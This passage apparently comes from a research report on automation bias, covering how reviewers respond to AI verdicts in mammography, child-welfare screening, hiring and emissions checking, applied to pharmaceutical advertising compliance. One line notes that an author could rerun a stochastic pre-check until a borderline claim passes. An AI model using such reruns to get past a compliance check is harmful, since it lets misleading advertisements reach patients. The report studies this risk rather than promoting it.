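| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 |

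In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 checked five times whether a test had used at least two meters and at least ten measurements for each. It returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two runs with opposite verdicts quoted different studies from the same document, so a reviewer who carefully checked the quoted evidence could have examined a different study depending on the run.

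A zero in the table means only that five runs gave the same result. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict within a day, but it gave a different verdict on one or two requests on the second day. A buyer who tested it on only one day would have missed this. Claude Haiku 4.5 also behaved differently depending on which company's service it ran on, so test results from one service may not apply to another.

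Suzuki also ran an open model on a dedicated server set up to give identical results, and all 700 answers were the same. The system is a product of Suzuki's employer, GFLOPS, which also funded the study, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results yet. Suzuki did not measure whether any of the verdicts were right, and a perfectly repeatable tool would also repeat any mistakes it made.

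Studies of models that grade other models' answers also find that consistency varies a lot. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four models chose the better of two answers, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for the most stable model to 9.7% for the least. The main model's flip rate on one set of questions was 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Its overall rankings were much steadier, because individual flips largely averaged out.

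A tool's average accuracy can look stable from one test to the next while its verdict on a borderline advertisement is close to random. Reviewers most want help with borderline items. If two reviewers each run the tool on the same one, they may see opposite verdicts, which could make them disagree more. A company could prevent this by storing one verdict for all reviewers, but if that verdict were wrong, they would all see the same mistake.

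An author could also benefit from the variation, perhaps unintentionally, by rerunning a pre-check. If a borderline claim has a 30% chance of passing each time and the runs are independent, an author who tries three times has a 66% chance that it passes at least once.

Lowering the temperature reduces inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 13.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. GPT-4.1-mini improved less, from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yamoah's model gave identical answers at three temperatures, but Yamoah's methods section also describes a procedure that always picks the most likely word. If the team used that procedure throughout, changing the temperature would have had no effect.

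Rewording a tool's instructions may change its verdicts more than rerunning it does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a pilot in astronomy in which a language model sorted the outcomes of research questions into categories. Two repeat tests with identical instructions gave kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered kappa to 0.68, and replacing the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions lowered it to 0.57. If compliance tools behave similarly, a vendor could change many verdicts just by rewording its instructions, and a reviewer who relies on the tool might approve a claim they had previously stopped.

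## How often does a wrong machine verdict change the decision to escalate?

Two mammography studies from 2026 suggest that a wrong AI verdict changes roughly one decision in three. An earlier study of radiologists and a hiring experiment found larger effects, while staff on an American child-protection hotline overruled many wrong scores. The type of error also matters, because people who easily dismiss a tool's false alarms can still be misled when it fails to flag a real problem.

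In breast screening, a radiologist who sees something suspicious escalates the case by recalling the woman for more tests. Otherwise, the woman waits for her next routine screening. An omission error means not recalling a woman because the AI missed her cancer, and a commission error means recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked something on her mammogram.

### Cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme to judge 60 mammograms, then judge them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each area out of 100. The team chose cases that the tool often got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 mammograms, marked something on 14 normal ones, and was right about the other 32.

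| Cases | Median recall rate without AI | Median recall rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| 14 normal mammograms the AI marked | 79% | 61% |

The typical reader recalled ten of the 14 missed cancers without the tool, but only five or six with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, writes that unassisted radiologists had a "32 percent higher" sensitivity, which is easy to misread as a relative change. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows that the 32 is the difference in percentage points between 71% without the tool and 39% with it. In relative terms, sensitivity on these cancers fell by 45%.

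The false alarms did not produce extra commission errors. Readers recalled fewer of the normal mammograms when the tool had marked them, perhaps partly because its low scores reassured them. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the tool marked three areas, scoring two of them 35 and the third 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, but only two did with it. A compliance tool that just labels a claim "possible breach" would give reviewers no score, so its false alarms could be harder to dismiss.

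Every reader judged the cases without AI first and may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. That would weaken both findings, because it would also lead readers to recall fewer women with cancer and fewer without it, which is the pattern in the table. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown whether this happened.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes, and the results give some support for an effect of the AI itself. Hall reports that readers searched the images differently only when the tool was wrong, but the change was small. On the cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, which hardly seems enough to explain a drop of 32 points. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

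This is similar to a second check in compliance, where a reviewer can easily take a missing flag as clearance. But the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and two thirds of the women had cancer. The readers also had little experience with AI. In ordinary use they would see far fewer errors, so they might trust the tool more. The study is good evidence that a missing flag can have a large effect, but a compliance team should not expect the same 32-point figure.

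### Why the same tools can still help

Other studies have found that AI makes radiologists more accurate overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions did better with AI than without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites a study published a week after Taib's in the same journal, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The Swedish MASAI trial, described earlier, also found more cancers with AI.

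These results are compatible with Taib's because they include all the cases where the tool is right. Suppose a tool misses a share *m* of cancers, and its silence lowers readers' sensitivity on those cancers by *d*. Readers will find as many cancers as before if the tool raises their sensitivity on the rest by

*g* = *dm* / (1 − *m*)

If *d* is 32 points and the tool misses 10% of cancers, reviewers need to gain 3.6 points on the cancers it flags to break even. If it misses 20%, they need to gain 8 points. Capital One's most accurate model missed 26% of breaches, and at that rate reviewers would need to gain 11 points on the breaches it flagged.

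Reviewers can therefore catch more breaches overall while getting much worse at catching the ones their tool misses. A company that measured only overall sensitivity would see an improvement. But a growing share of the breaches it still published would be of types the tool can't detect, and a regulator might find many of the same type at once.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should concentrate on missing fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. But dismissing them takes time. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

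### Advice that is off by one category

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps of the areas that most influenced its verdict. At least a month passed between sessions.

Radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram looks on a scale called BI-RADS. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling the radiologists, which made those grades wrong but believable. The radiologists saw the AI's advice before making a judgement in half of these cases, and afterwards in the other half. The table shows how often they followed the wrong advice when they had no heatmaps.

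| Radiologists' experience | Advice shown first | Advice shown after their own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All | 36.1% | 33.9% |

(The figures for medium experience follow from the published totals if each group read the same number of cases.)

The last column counts cases in which a radiologist had reached the right answer and then changed it to match the AI's wrong one. The advice clearly did harm in these cases. The column for advice shown first is harder to interpret, because the radiologists would have got some of those cases wrong on their own. Without AI, they got 86% of the cases that the researchers had not altered right.

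Advice shown first misled the radiologists in 65 of 180 cases, and advice shown afterwards in 61 of 180. In his article on training, Pesapane calls forming one's own reading first "the cheapest available protection" against being anchored by the AI. His experiment gives only weak support for that, at least when the reader can still change the answer. (The two columns measure slightly different things, so the experiment does not rule it out either.)

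More experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often, but each experience group had only two people, so the difference could easily come from the individuals. With heatmaps, both rates fell by roughly half, to 18% when the advice came first and 17% when it came afterwards. But the heatmap session was always last, when the radiologists had more practice with the tool.

The rates combine advice that was too alarming with advice that was too reassuring, so they can't show whether omission or commission errors were more common. They probably also overstate how many recall decisions changed, because moving a mammogram from "normal" to "benign" changes its grade, but the woman still isn't recalled. Similarly, a compliance reviewer might accept a tool's rating of a claim as low risk instead of medium risk but release the advertisement either way.

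An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

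Those gaps include both the help radiologists got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. As in the Milan experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong once the errors began, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real tool.

### Choices with no clear right answer

Many judgements about advertisements are less clear-cut than reading a scan. A hiring experiment shows how much advice can influence people's choices when the options are about equally good.

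Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes for each decision to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the right qualifications. Each participant made one decision without advice and then three with recommendations designed by the researchers. Some recommendations were balanced, and others favoured White or non-White candidates to a moderate or extreme degree.

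Choosing three people from these four meant choosing more from one group than from the other. For high-status jobs, the results were as follows.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
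| Always favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always favoured non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the AI always favoured White candidates, the share of choices with a White majority rose by 41 percentage points. About 51% of choices had no White majority without advice, so the advice changed roughly four in five of these, assuming it pushed nobody the other way. The effect was similar for low-status jobs.

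That is much more than the radiologists' one in three, probably in large part because the candidates were equally qualified. Following the AI did not make any single choice worse, and the bias was visible only across many choices. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and their choices did not affect real hiring. The researchers excluded choices that included the unqualified candidate, so the figures describe people who were at least somewhat attentive.

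The experiment can't separate omission errors from commission errors. Participants had to choose exactly three people, so favouring one qualified candidate meant rejecting another.

Even participants who thought the AI's advice was poor followed it to some extent. When the AI always favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, those participants became about 45 points less likely to choose a White majority. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers who say they distrust a tool may still be influenced by it.

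The closest equivalent in compliance is a tool that is consistently lenient towards one brand or one style of claim. Reviewers might follow it on every borderline advertisement and be able to defend each decision. Only a comparison across brands would show that they had applied different standards.

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), listed on Utrecht University's research portal, reports experiments on a task with clearer answers, screening research abstracts for a literature review. The 977 participants were graduate students and professionals in Western countries and people with bachelor's degrees in Asia. The researchers preregistered the experiments and randomly assigned participants to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI verdict. They also varied whether an abstract appeared with the name of a prestigious journal.

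The AI's verdict strongly influenced decisions in all three groups. Journal prestige had much less influence, and mainly led people to include irrelevant abstracts. In this task, people can wrongly exclude a relevant abstract because the AI disapproved of it (an omission error) or include an irrelevant one because the AI recommended it (a commission error). The experiments show that the AI's influence extends beyond radiologists and beyond one kind of participant, but not how large it would be for trained compliance staff.

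### Hotline staff who overruled the score

Child-protection hotlines provide the best evidence that experienced staff can resist a wrong verdict. Staff hear reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to escalate each one by sending an investigator.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016, the county introduced a tool that used administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw wrong scores. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been.

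Scores that were too low did not noticeably increase omission errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whether the displayed score was high or low. Their judgement seems to have been good, since more than half of the investigated cases in the 11 to 15 range with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

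Scores that were too high had more influence. Staff investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, and 66% of all cases with that label. They overruled the other 43% of wrong labels even though they needed permission to do so. Staff investigated about 45% of cases overall, so they would have investigated some of the wrongly labelled cases anyway, and not all of the 57% were commission errors.

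This is the reverse of Taib's result, where a missing mark had a large effect and false alarms had none. The effort needed to disagree may explain the difference. Hotline staff had to ask a supervisor before rejecting a mandatory label, but could ignore a low score on their own. A radiologist has to find an unmarked cancer without help, but can dismiss a mark in a few seconds. Two studies can't establish this, but a company should at least consider which verdicts its system makes harder to overrule.

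Hotline staff had also heard the call, which was not part of the score, and could look up the correct records themselves. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so staff did not often have to overrule a very large error. A "correct" score here is the one the tool should have displayed, which could still be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

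A compliance reviewer who opens the drug's label and the trial report is in a similar position, because they may find a problem that the tool could not detect. A reviewer who reads only the advertisement and the tool's verdict lacks this advantage and is more like the radiologists.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, in a sample covering 4,681 children. They could see a risk score for only some families, chosen at random. No score made an investigation mandatory.

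The children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment was also slightly lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the index's components in advance, but not the method of combining them.

The teams investigated about 30% of cases with or without the score, so the improvement came from choosing different families. Omission errors seem to have become less serious. Among children with the highest score whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above when the team had seen it. There may also have been fewer needless investigations, since investigators found injuries on about 11%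 of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% without it.

In the trial, teams were about as likely to investigate children with low scores as children with high scores, and seeing the score changed this very little. A wrong score would therefore probably have changed few decisions on its own. The researchers did not alter any scores, though, so the trial doesn't measure how teams respond to wrong ones.

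The score summarised only the family's history, and the teams knew that it left out the new allegation. Their notes suggest that it prompted them to think about what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills found the greatest benefit in complicated cases, including those where the team's notes showed uncertainty. A compliance tool could work similarly if it showed reviewers earlier complaints and rulings on a claim without labelling the claim compliant. Most automated screening instead gives a verdict on the item itself, which leaves the reviewer with less reason to look further.

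### What each error costs a compliance team

A compliance team will usually have far more opportunities for commission errors than for omission errors, because most items are compliant. Used as a second check, the tool in the earlier example of 1,000 items would miss an average of 2.5 of the 50 breaches and wrongly flag 190 compliant items.

If reviewers' sensitivity fell by 32 points when the machine failed to flag a breach, as in Taib's study, the company would publish 0.8 more breaches per 1,000 items. If reviewers also wrongly stopped a third of the false alarms, roughly the rate at which the Milan radiologists followed wrong advice, they would stop 63 compliant items per 1,000, or about 79 for each extra breach published.

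At four hours of staff time per escalation, as assumed earlier, 79 needless stops would take about 316 hours. An advertisement that leaves out a serious risk could easily cost a company more than that time is worth, and it may also harm patients. A missing date or reference number would probably cost less. With a less accurate tool, the balance shifts towards omission errors. Capital One's most accurate model would leave 13 of the 50 breaches unflagged, and the same assumptions give about 31 needless stops for each extra breach.

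These ratios may exaggerate the number of commission errors. Taib's readers made no more of them with the tool than without it, and a brand manager whose compliant advertisement is stopped will usually object. The reviewer then has to look for the rule it breaks, and may find there isn't one. Nobody has the same reason to question an advertisement that both the tool and the reviewer have cleared, so an omission error can go unnoticed until a customer, competitor or regulator complains.

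Omission errors are therefore the greater danger for serious breaches, even though a company will hear more about commission errors. Complaints from marketing could persuade it to make the tool less sensitive. That would reduce false alarms, but more breaches would reach reviewers without a flag, which is when Taib's readers did worst.

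## What makes reviewers more likely to accept a wrong verdict?

People accept more wrong verdicts when disagreeing takes extra work and when they already think well of AI. They also miss most of the errors that only someone who knows the rules can see. The main evidence for all of this comes from one large experiment on corporate emissions figures. Time pressure probably matters too. Rare breaches and frequent false alarms are plausible causes, but the evidence on them is much weaker.

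### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people online in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and the participant marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong, and experts had already worked out the right answers.

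Everyone saw ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three features of the task.

| Feature | One half of participants | The other half | Effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Only marked a value as incorrect | Also had to type the right value | Fewer corrections with the extra step |
| First three tables | AI right on all three | AI wrong on all three | No clear difference |
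| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No clear difference |

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI's value was wrong in four of them. *Undercorrection* is the share of wrong values that a participant accepted, and *overcorrection* is the share of correct values that they rejected. A participant who accepted one of the four wrong values and rejected one of the three correct ones would score 25% for undercorrection and 33% for overcorrection. In compliance, the nearest equivalents are releasing an item that the tool wrongly cleared and stopping one that it rightly cleared.

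Participants earned £1.95 for the task, and the average participant had a one-in-ten chance of a £0.75 bonus, an expected value of less than 8p. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards.

More surprisingly, people who had just watched the AI get three tables in a row wrong went on to accept about as many wrong values as people who had watched it get all three right. Other research did find an effect from early errors. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 participants, one of 35 reviewed in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), people who first saw what a system did well relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underrated it.

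One possible reason for the difference is that more than half of the later values in the emissions task were wrong, so a good first impression didn't last long. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't count on a few early mistakes to make its reviewers careful.

### The effort of disagreeing

When participants had to type the right value, they made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. Beck and colleagues call this a weak tendency, but it matches a well-known problem in surveys, where respondents who learn that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions start to say "no".

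The preprint's results are more mixed than its abstract, which presents the extra step as harmful. Accuracy was slightly higher when people had to supply the right value (68% compared with 66%, *p* = 0.028), but a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent found no difference.

People can accept more errors without becoming less accurate overall if they also reject fewer correct values, and they did. With four wrong values in seven, accuracy is

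(4/7)(1 − *u*) + (3/7)(1 − *o*)

where *u* is undercorrection and *o* is overcorrection. If undercorrection rose by 2 points, for example, overcorrection would have to fall by about 7 points for accuracy to rise by 2.

In the abstract of the journal version (*Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026), Beck and colleagues repeat that people made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, but they make no claim about accuracy in that condition. The extra step seems to have changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed errors equally, but a medicines company would much rather query a sound advertisement than release one that hides a serious risk.

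Having to supply the right value may have reduced needless corrections by sending people back to the table, where some found that the AI had been right. People spent longer when they had to supply corrections, according to an earlier version of the study in Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*. But someone who suspected an error and couldn't work out the right value had to guess or accept the AI's. A compliance reviewer is in a similar position if a page seems misleading but they can't name the rule it breaks.

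In the experiment, disagreeing meant typing one number. In practice, a reviewer may be able to release a cleared advertisement with one click, whereas escalating it requires a written reason, delays the campaign and takes up a colleague's time. The reviewer has to deal with much of this the same day. If they miss a breach, the company may face the consequences months later, or nobody may ever notice.

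If the effect grows with the effort required, it could be considerably larger in compliance. But the experiment tested only one small extra step, and its participants had no professional duty to get the answer right. Extra effort also doesn't always stop reviewers from overruling a wrong verdict. The hotline staff in Allegheny County overruled 43% of wrong "mandatory" labels even though they had to ask a supervisor.

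The same pressure can also lead reviewers to dismiss correct flags. If a reviewer can dismiss a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to act on it, releasing the item is easier. The pressure favors whichever decision takes less work, and that depends on how the company has set up its approval system.

Reviewers may also accept a clearance for sound reasons rather than out of laziness. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that an advertisement contains a breach, then sees that a tool has cleared it. The tool catches 95% of breaches and clears 80% of compliant items. If the reviewer trusts those figures, the chance of a breach falls to about 6% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80)), which may seem too low to justify several hours of colleagues' time.

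That reasoning is sound only if the tool catches this type of breach as reliably as it catches others. If it catches only 30% of advertisements that leave out an important risk, the chance of a breach is still 47% after the tool clears the advertisement. A reviewer who knows only the tool's average sensitivity will therefore drop well-founded doubts about the breaches the tool is worst at detecting.

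### Errors that depend on the rules

The type of error made far more difference than anything the researchers varied.

| What was wrong with the AI's value | Share of participants who caught it | Similar problem in an advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Digits copied wrongly | 82% | A trial result of 46% appears as 64% |
| Right digits, but from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% | The figure belongs to a different trial outcome |
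| Value that didn't meet the task's definitions | 31% | A relative risk appears without the absolute risk |

Anyone can find the errors in the top two rows by comparing the value with the table. To find the last type, a person also has to know what counts as a valid answer. The definitions required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount. Participants had seen these definitions in a tutorial, and every screen repeated them at the bottom. Participants still did worse than random guessing, as more than two thirds accepted a value that didn't meet the definitions.

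This is the closest of the three to compliance work. A reviewer who checked the invented blood pressure advertisement only by comparing its "40%" with the cited trial would have approved it.

The low figure may reflect a lack of knowledge more than trust in the AI. In another table, about the company BlackBerry, the AI's value was correct, but participants needed to understand two ways of counting emissions from electricity to see why. Only 21% got it right, and the rest overruled the correct value. In both cases, people may have gone by what the table seemed to show.

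Everyone in the experiment worked with the AI's values, so the results can't show how many errors people would have missed without them. Each percentage is also based on a handful of tables at most, and the 31% could reflect a single unusually hard table.

Trained compliance reviewers should do better than 31%, because professional experience is the strongest protection Romeo and Conti found in their review. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians, for instance, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice about wounds. In another study, 40 students relied less on wrong AI predictions about loans when they had background knowledge about lending.

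But experience may protect reviewers less against omission errors, which matter most. According to Romeo and Conti, the less experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment made more commission errors than their senior colleagues, but omission errors were about as common at every level. If that is also true in compliance, a senior signatory will be better than a junior reviewer at rejecting a bad flag, but no better at noticing a breach that the tool missed.

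A good pre-check could also make reviewers look worse. Suppose a company's breaches were divided equally among the three types in the table. If its reviewers caught the same share of each type as Beck's participants, they would catch 63% overall. If a pre-check removed every miscopied digit and every figure taken from the wrong place before submission, only breaches that depend on the rules would remain. The reviewers would catch 31% of those, although their skill hadn't changed.

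### What reviewers already believe

In the emissions task, people with a more favourable view of AI made fewer corrections, accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. This was still true after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They had surveyed people about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before inviting them to check the tables, so that the survey wouldn't influence their answers. Of those surveyed, 1,230 completed the task.

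According to the abstract, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may also differ in other ways, such as being more used to reading tables.

The task also favoured sceptics because most of the values that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptic has 5 points less undercorrection than an enthusiast but 5 points more overcorrection. If four values in seven are wrong, the sceptic is slightly more accurate. If only 5% were wrong, the sceptic would be 4.5 points less accurate, because nearly all the extra rejections would be mistakes. Sceptics would still miss fewer errors, which is probably what a company cares about most, but they would also send many more sound items to colleagues.

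The other 1,554 participants, who hadn't taken the survey, performed much like those who were more favourable to AI. A company that asks for volunteers to try a new tool may attract even more enthusiasts. Its pilot could then show high trust and few complaints while the volunteers miss errors that a more sceptical team would have caught.

Trust also predicts reliance in much of the research that Romeo and Conti reviewed, but what people say about a tool can be a poor guide to what they do. In one study, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from AI as lower in quality and followed it anyway. In another, 9,000 people classified aircraft with AI advice. Those who knew little about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most struck the best balance. A short training course might therefore do harm if it gives reviewers confidence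 in AI without teaching them where it fails. (The study compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't test a course.)

Three of the 35 studies found no general automation bias. Their participants included 124 police officers and people who made decisions about teachers' contracts or mental health diagnoses. They tended to follow advice only when it agreed with what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies don't explain why other people follow wrong advice even when they say they distrust it.

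Under either account, a reviewer with a launch date approaching is more likely to accept a wrong clearance. Someone who already wants to approve an advertisement will take the clearance as confirmation, even if they would have questioned a flag on the same page.

Reviewers may also use a tool's explanation as a reason to stop checking. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Heatmaps seemed to help the radiologists in Milan, though extra practice may explain the improvement. A maze experiment with 731 people suggests that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier than doing the task unaided. If so, a link to the relevant sentence in the drug's label should help reviewers more than a fluent paragraph about why the advertisement complies.

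In their review, Romeo and Conti found little support for the common assumption that holding people accountable makes them check more carefully. In a hiring study with 93 participants, stressing their responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, but warning them that the system could make errors did. This conflicts with Laux and Ruschemeier, who include whether people have to answer for their decisions in their list of causes. But a reminder in an experiment is much weaker than the prospect of losing a professional licence, so the question is still open for doctors who certify advertisements.

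The review's evidence is weaker than its totals suggest. Its studies had 19,774 participants, but the aircraft study supplied nearly half of them, and 12 of the 35 studies had 45 people or fewer. The review also excluded conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their work on how people use AI. None of the 35 studies involved checking advertisements.

### Rare breaches, false alarms and time pressure

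Screening makes breaches rare among the items it clears. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a reviewer working without a tool would see a breach in one item in 20, or about one a day at 20 minutes per item. The tool with 95% sensitivity clears about 762 items, and only 2.5 of those contain a breach. A reviewer who read only cleared items would see a breach about once every 13 working days. After two weeks of correct clearances, it would be natural for the reviewer to read the next item less carefully.

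The experiments on AI advice, including Beck's study and the mammography experiments, can't show how much less carefully people review when errors are rare, because the tools they use make so many mistakes. Researchers need enough errors to measure, and at the rate in the example, a participant would have to review cleared items for about 1,000 hours to see ten. If rarity does make people less careful, these experiments understate how often reviewers would accept a wrong clearance in ordinary work.

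There is some indirect evidence that reviewers are more likely to accept a wrong verdict when errors are rare. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti cite, concluded that a more accurate tool can lead people to trust it more and check it less. Long runs of similar work may also change people's standards. In a separate study in Beck's dissertation, people labelling statements became slightly less likely to call them hateful or offensive as they went on. They might have become tired or used to the material. Neither finding isolates the effect of rare errors, and Romeo and Conti don't include rarity in their list of causes.

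Frequent false alarms aren't on their list either, but they could lead reviewers to dismiss flags out of habit. With a false alarm rate of 40% and breaches in 5% of items, only 11% of flags are correct. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about eight times in nine, but would also release every breach the tool had found.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that a tool's frequent false alarms will make reviewers suspicious of its clearances. Matzen and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 1,435 people looked for objects in images with a computer's help. Participants found it harder to notice that the computer had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm. Reviewers could therefore learn that a tool's flags are unreliable and still trust it when it flags nothing. However, the study compared the two types of error and did not compare tools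 with many and few false alarms.

There is at least direct evidence for time pressure. Cao and colleagues asked 40 people to make their own initial judgement before seeing an AI's suggestion, and limited their time both before and after they saw it. People with less time to decide after seeing the suggestion moved further towards it, while those with more time beforehand relied more on their own judgement. The effect depended on the task, since people resisted the AI more in spatial reasoning than when estimating how many objects they could see. In a larger study, Rastogi and colleagues asked 479 participants to predict students' performance and also found that extra time helped people move away from an AI's wrong suggestion.

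These tasks were short, whereas a reviewer may have a promotional piece for days. But the reviewer may not open it until an hour before the committee meets, with the tool's verdict already at the top of the page. They would then have no time to form their own view and little time to question the verdict.

Very short review times may reveal someone who isn't reading at all, but a company can't easily use time records to identify a reviewer who reads the whole page and still accepts a wrong verdict. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and they didn't slow down when the AI was wrong. Those who spent longest on the whole task accepted fewer wrong values in the regression, but they also rejected more correct ones.

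## Which ways of dividing the work between tool and reviewer do better?

In the most informative experiment, accuracy was highest when software decided the cases it rated most certain and people decided the rest. People also spent less than half as much time as when they judged every case. But the experiment counted all mistakes equally, and a company that copied its rule unchanged could release all of its non-compliant content. The evidence for milder remedies, such as asking reviewers to judge before they see the tool's verdict or warning them that the tool makes mistakes, is weaker and less encouraging.

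### Five ways to check a fact

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people recruited online in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

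GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the chance that each statement was true. The team calibrated these estimates against the known answers, so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, with the AI's probability estimate shown for each. The team used their answers to calculate *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see an estimate of *x*. The paper calls *V* a sufficient statistic because a designer can use it to predict the accuracy of many other arrangements without knowing anything else about people's biases, effort or knowledge. This works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see, and not on how it is worded or which other cases the software has already decided.

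Software that decides alone calls a statement true if *x* is above one half and false otherwise. It is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should therefore automate a case when

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

Three points on the curve show how the rule works.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | People who see the estimate are right | Software alone is right | Who should decide |
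|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | Software |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | People |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | Software |

Participants' own knowledge and searches improved on the AI's estimate between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy the AI.

*V* can also help decide how much to tell people about the cases they keep. Suppose half of a batch has an estimate of 24% and half has 81%. People who see the exact estimates get 76% right on average. If the designer instead shows them a single figure of about 52% for the whole batch, *V* predicts about 63%. The curve bends upwards along its whole length, or close to it, so making the estimates less precise never helps. Precise estimates can also make people lazy, and some earlier research found that people did better with a less precise AI, so this result was not certain in advance.

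In the second stage, the team tested five designs on about 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each design.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
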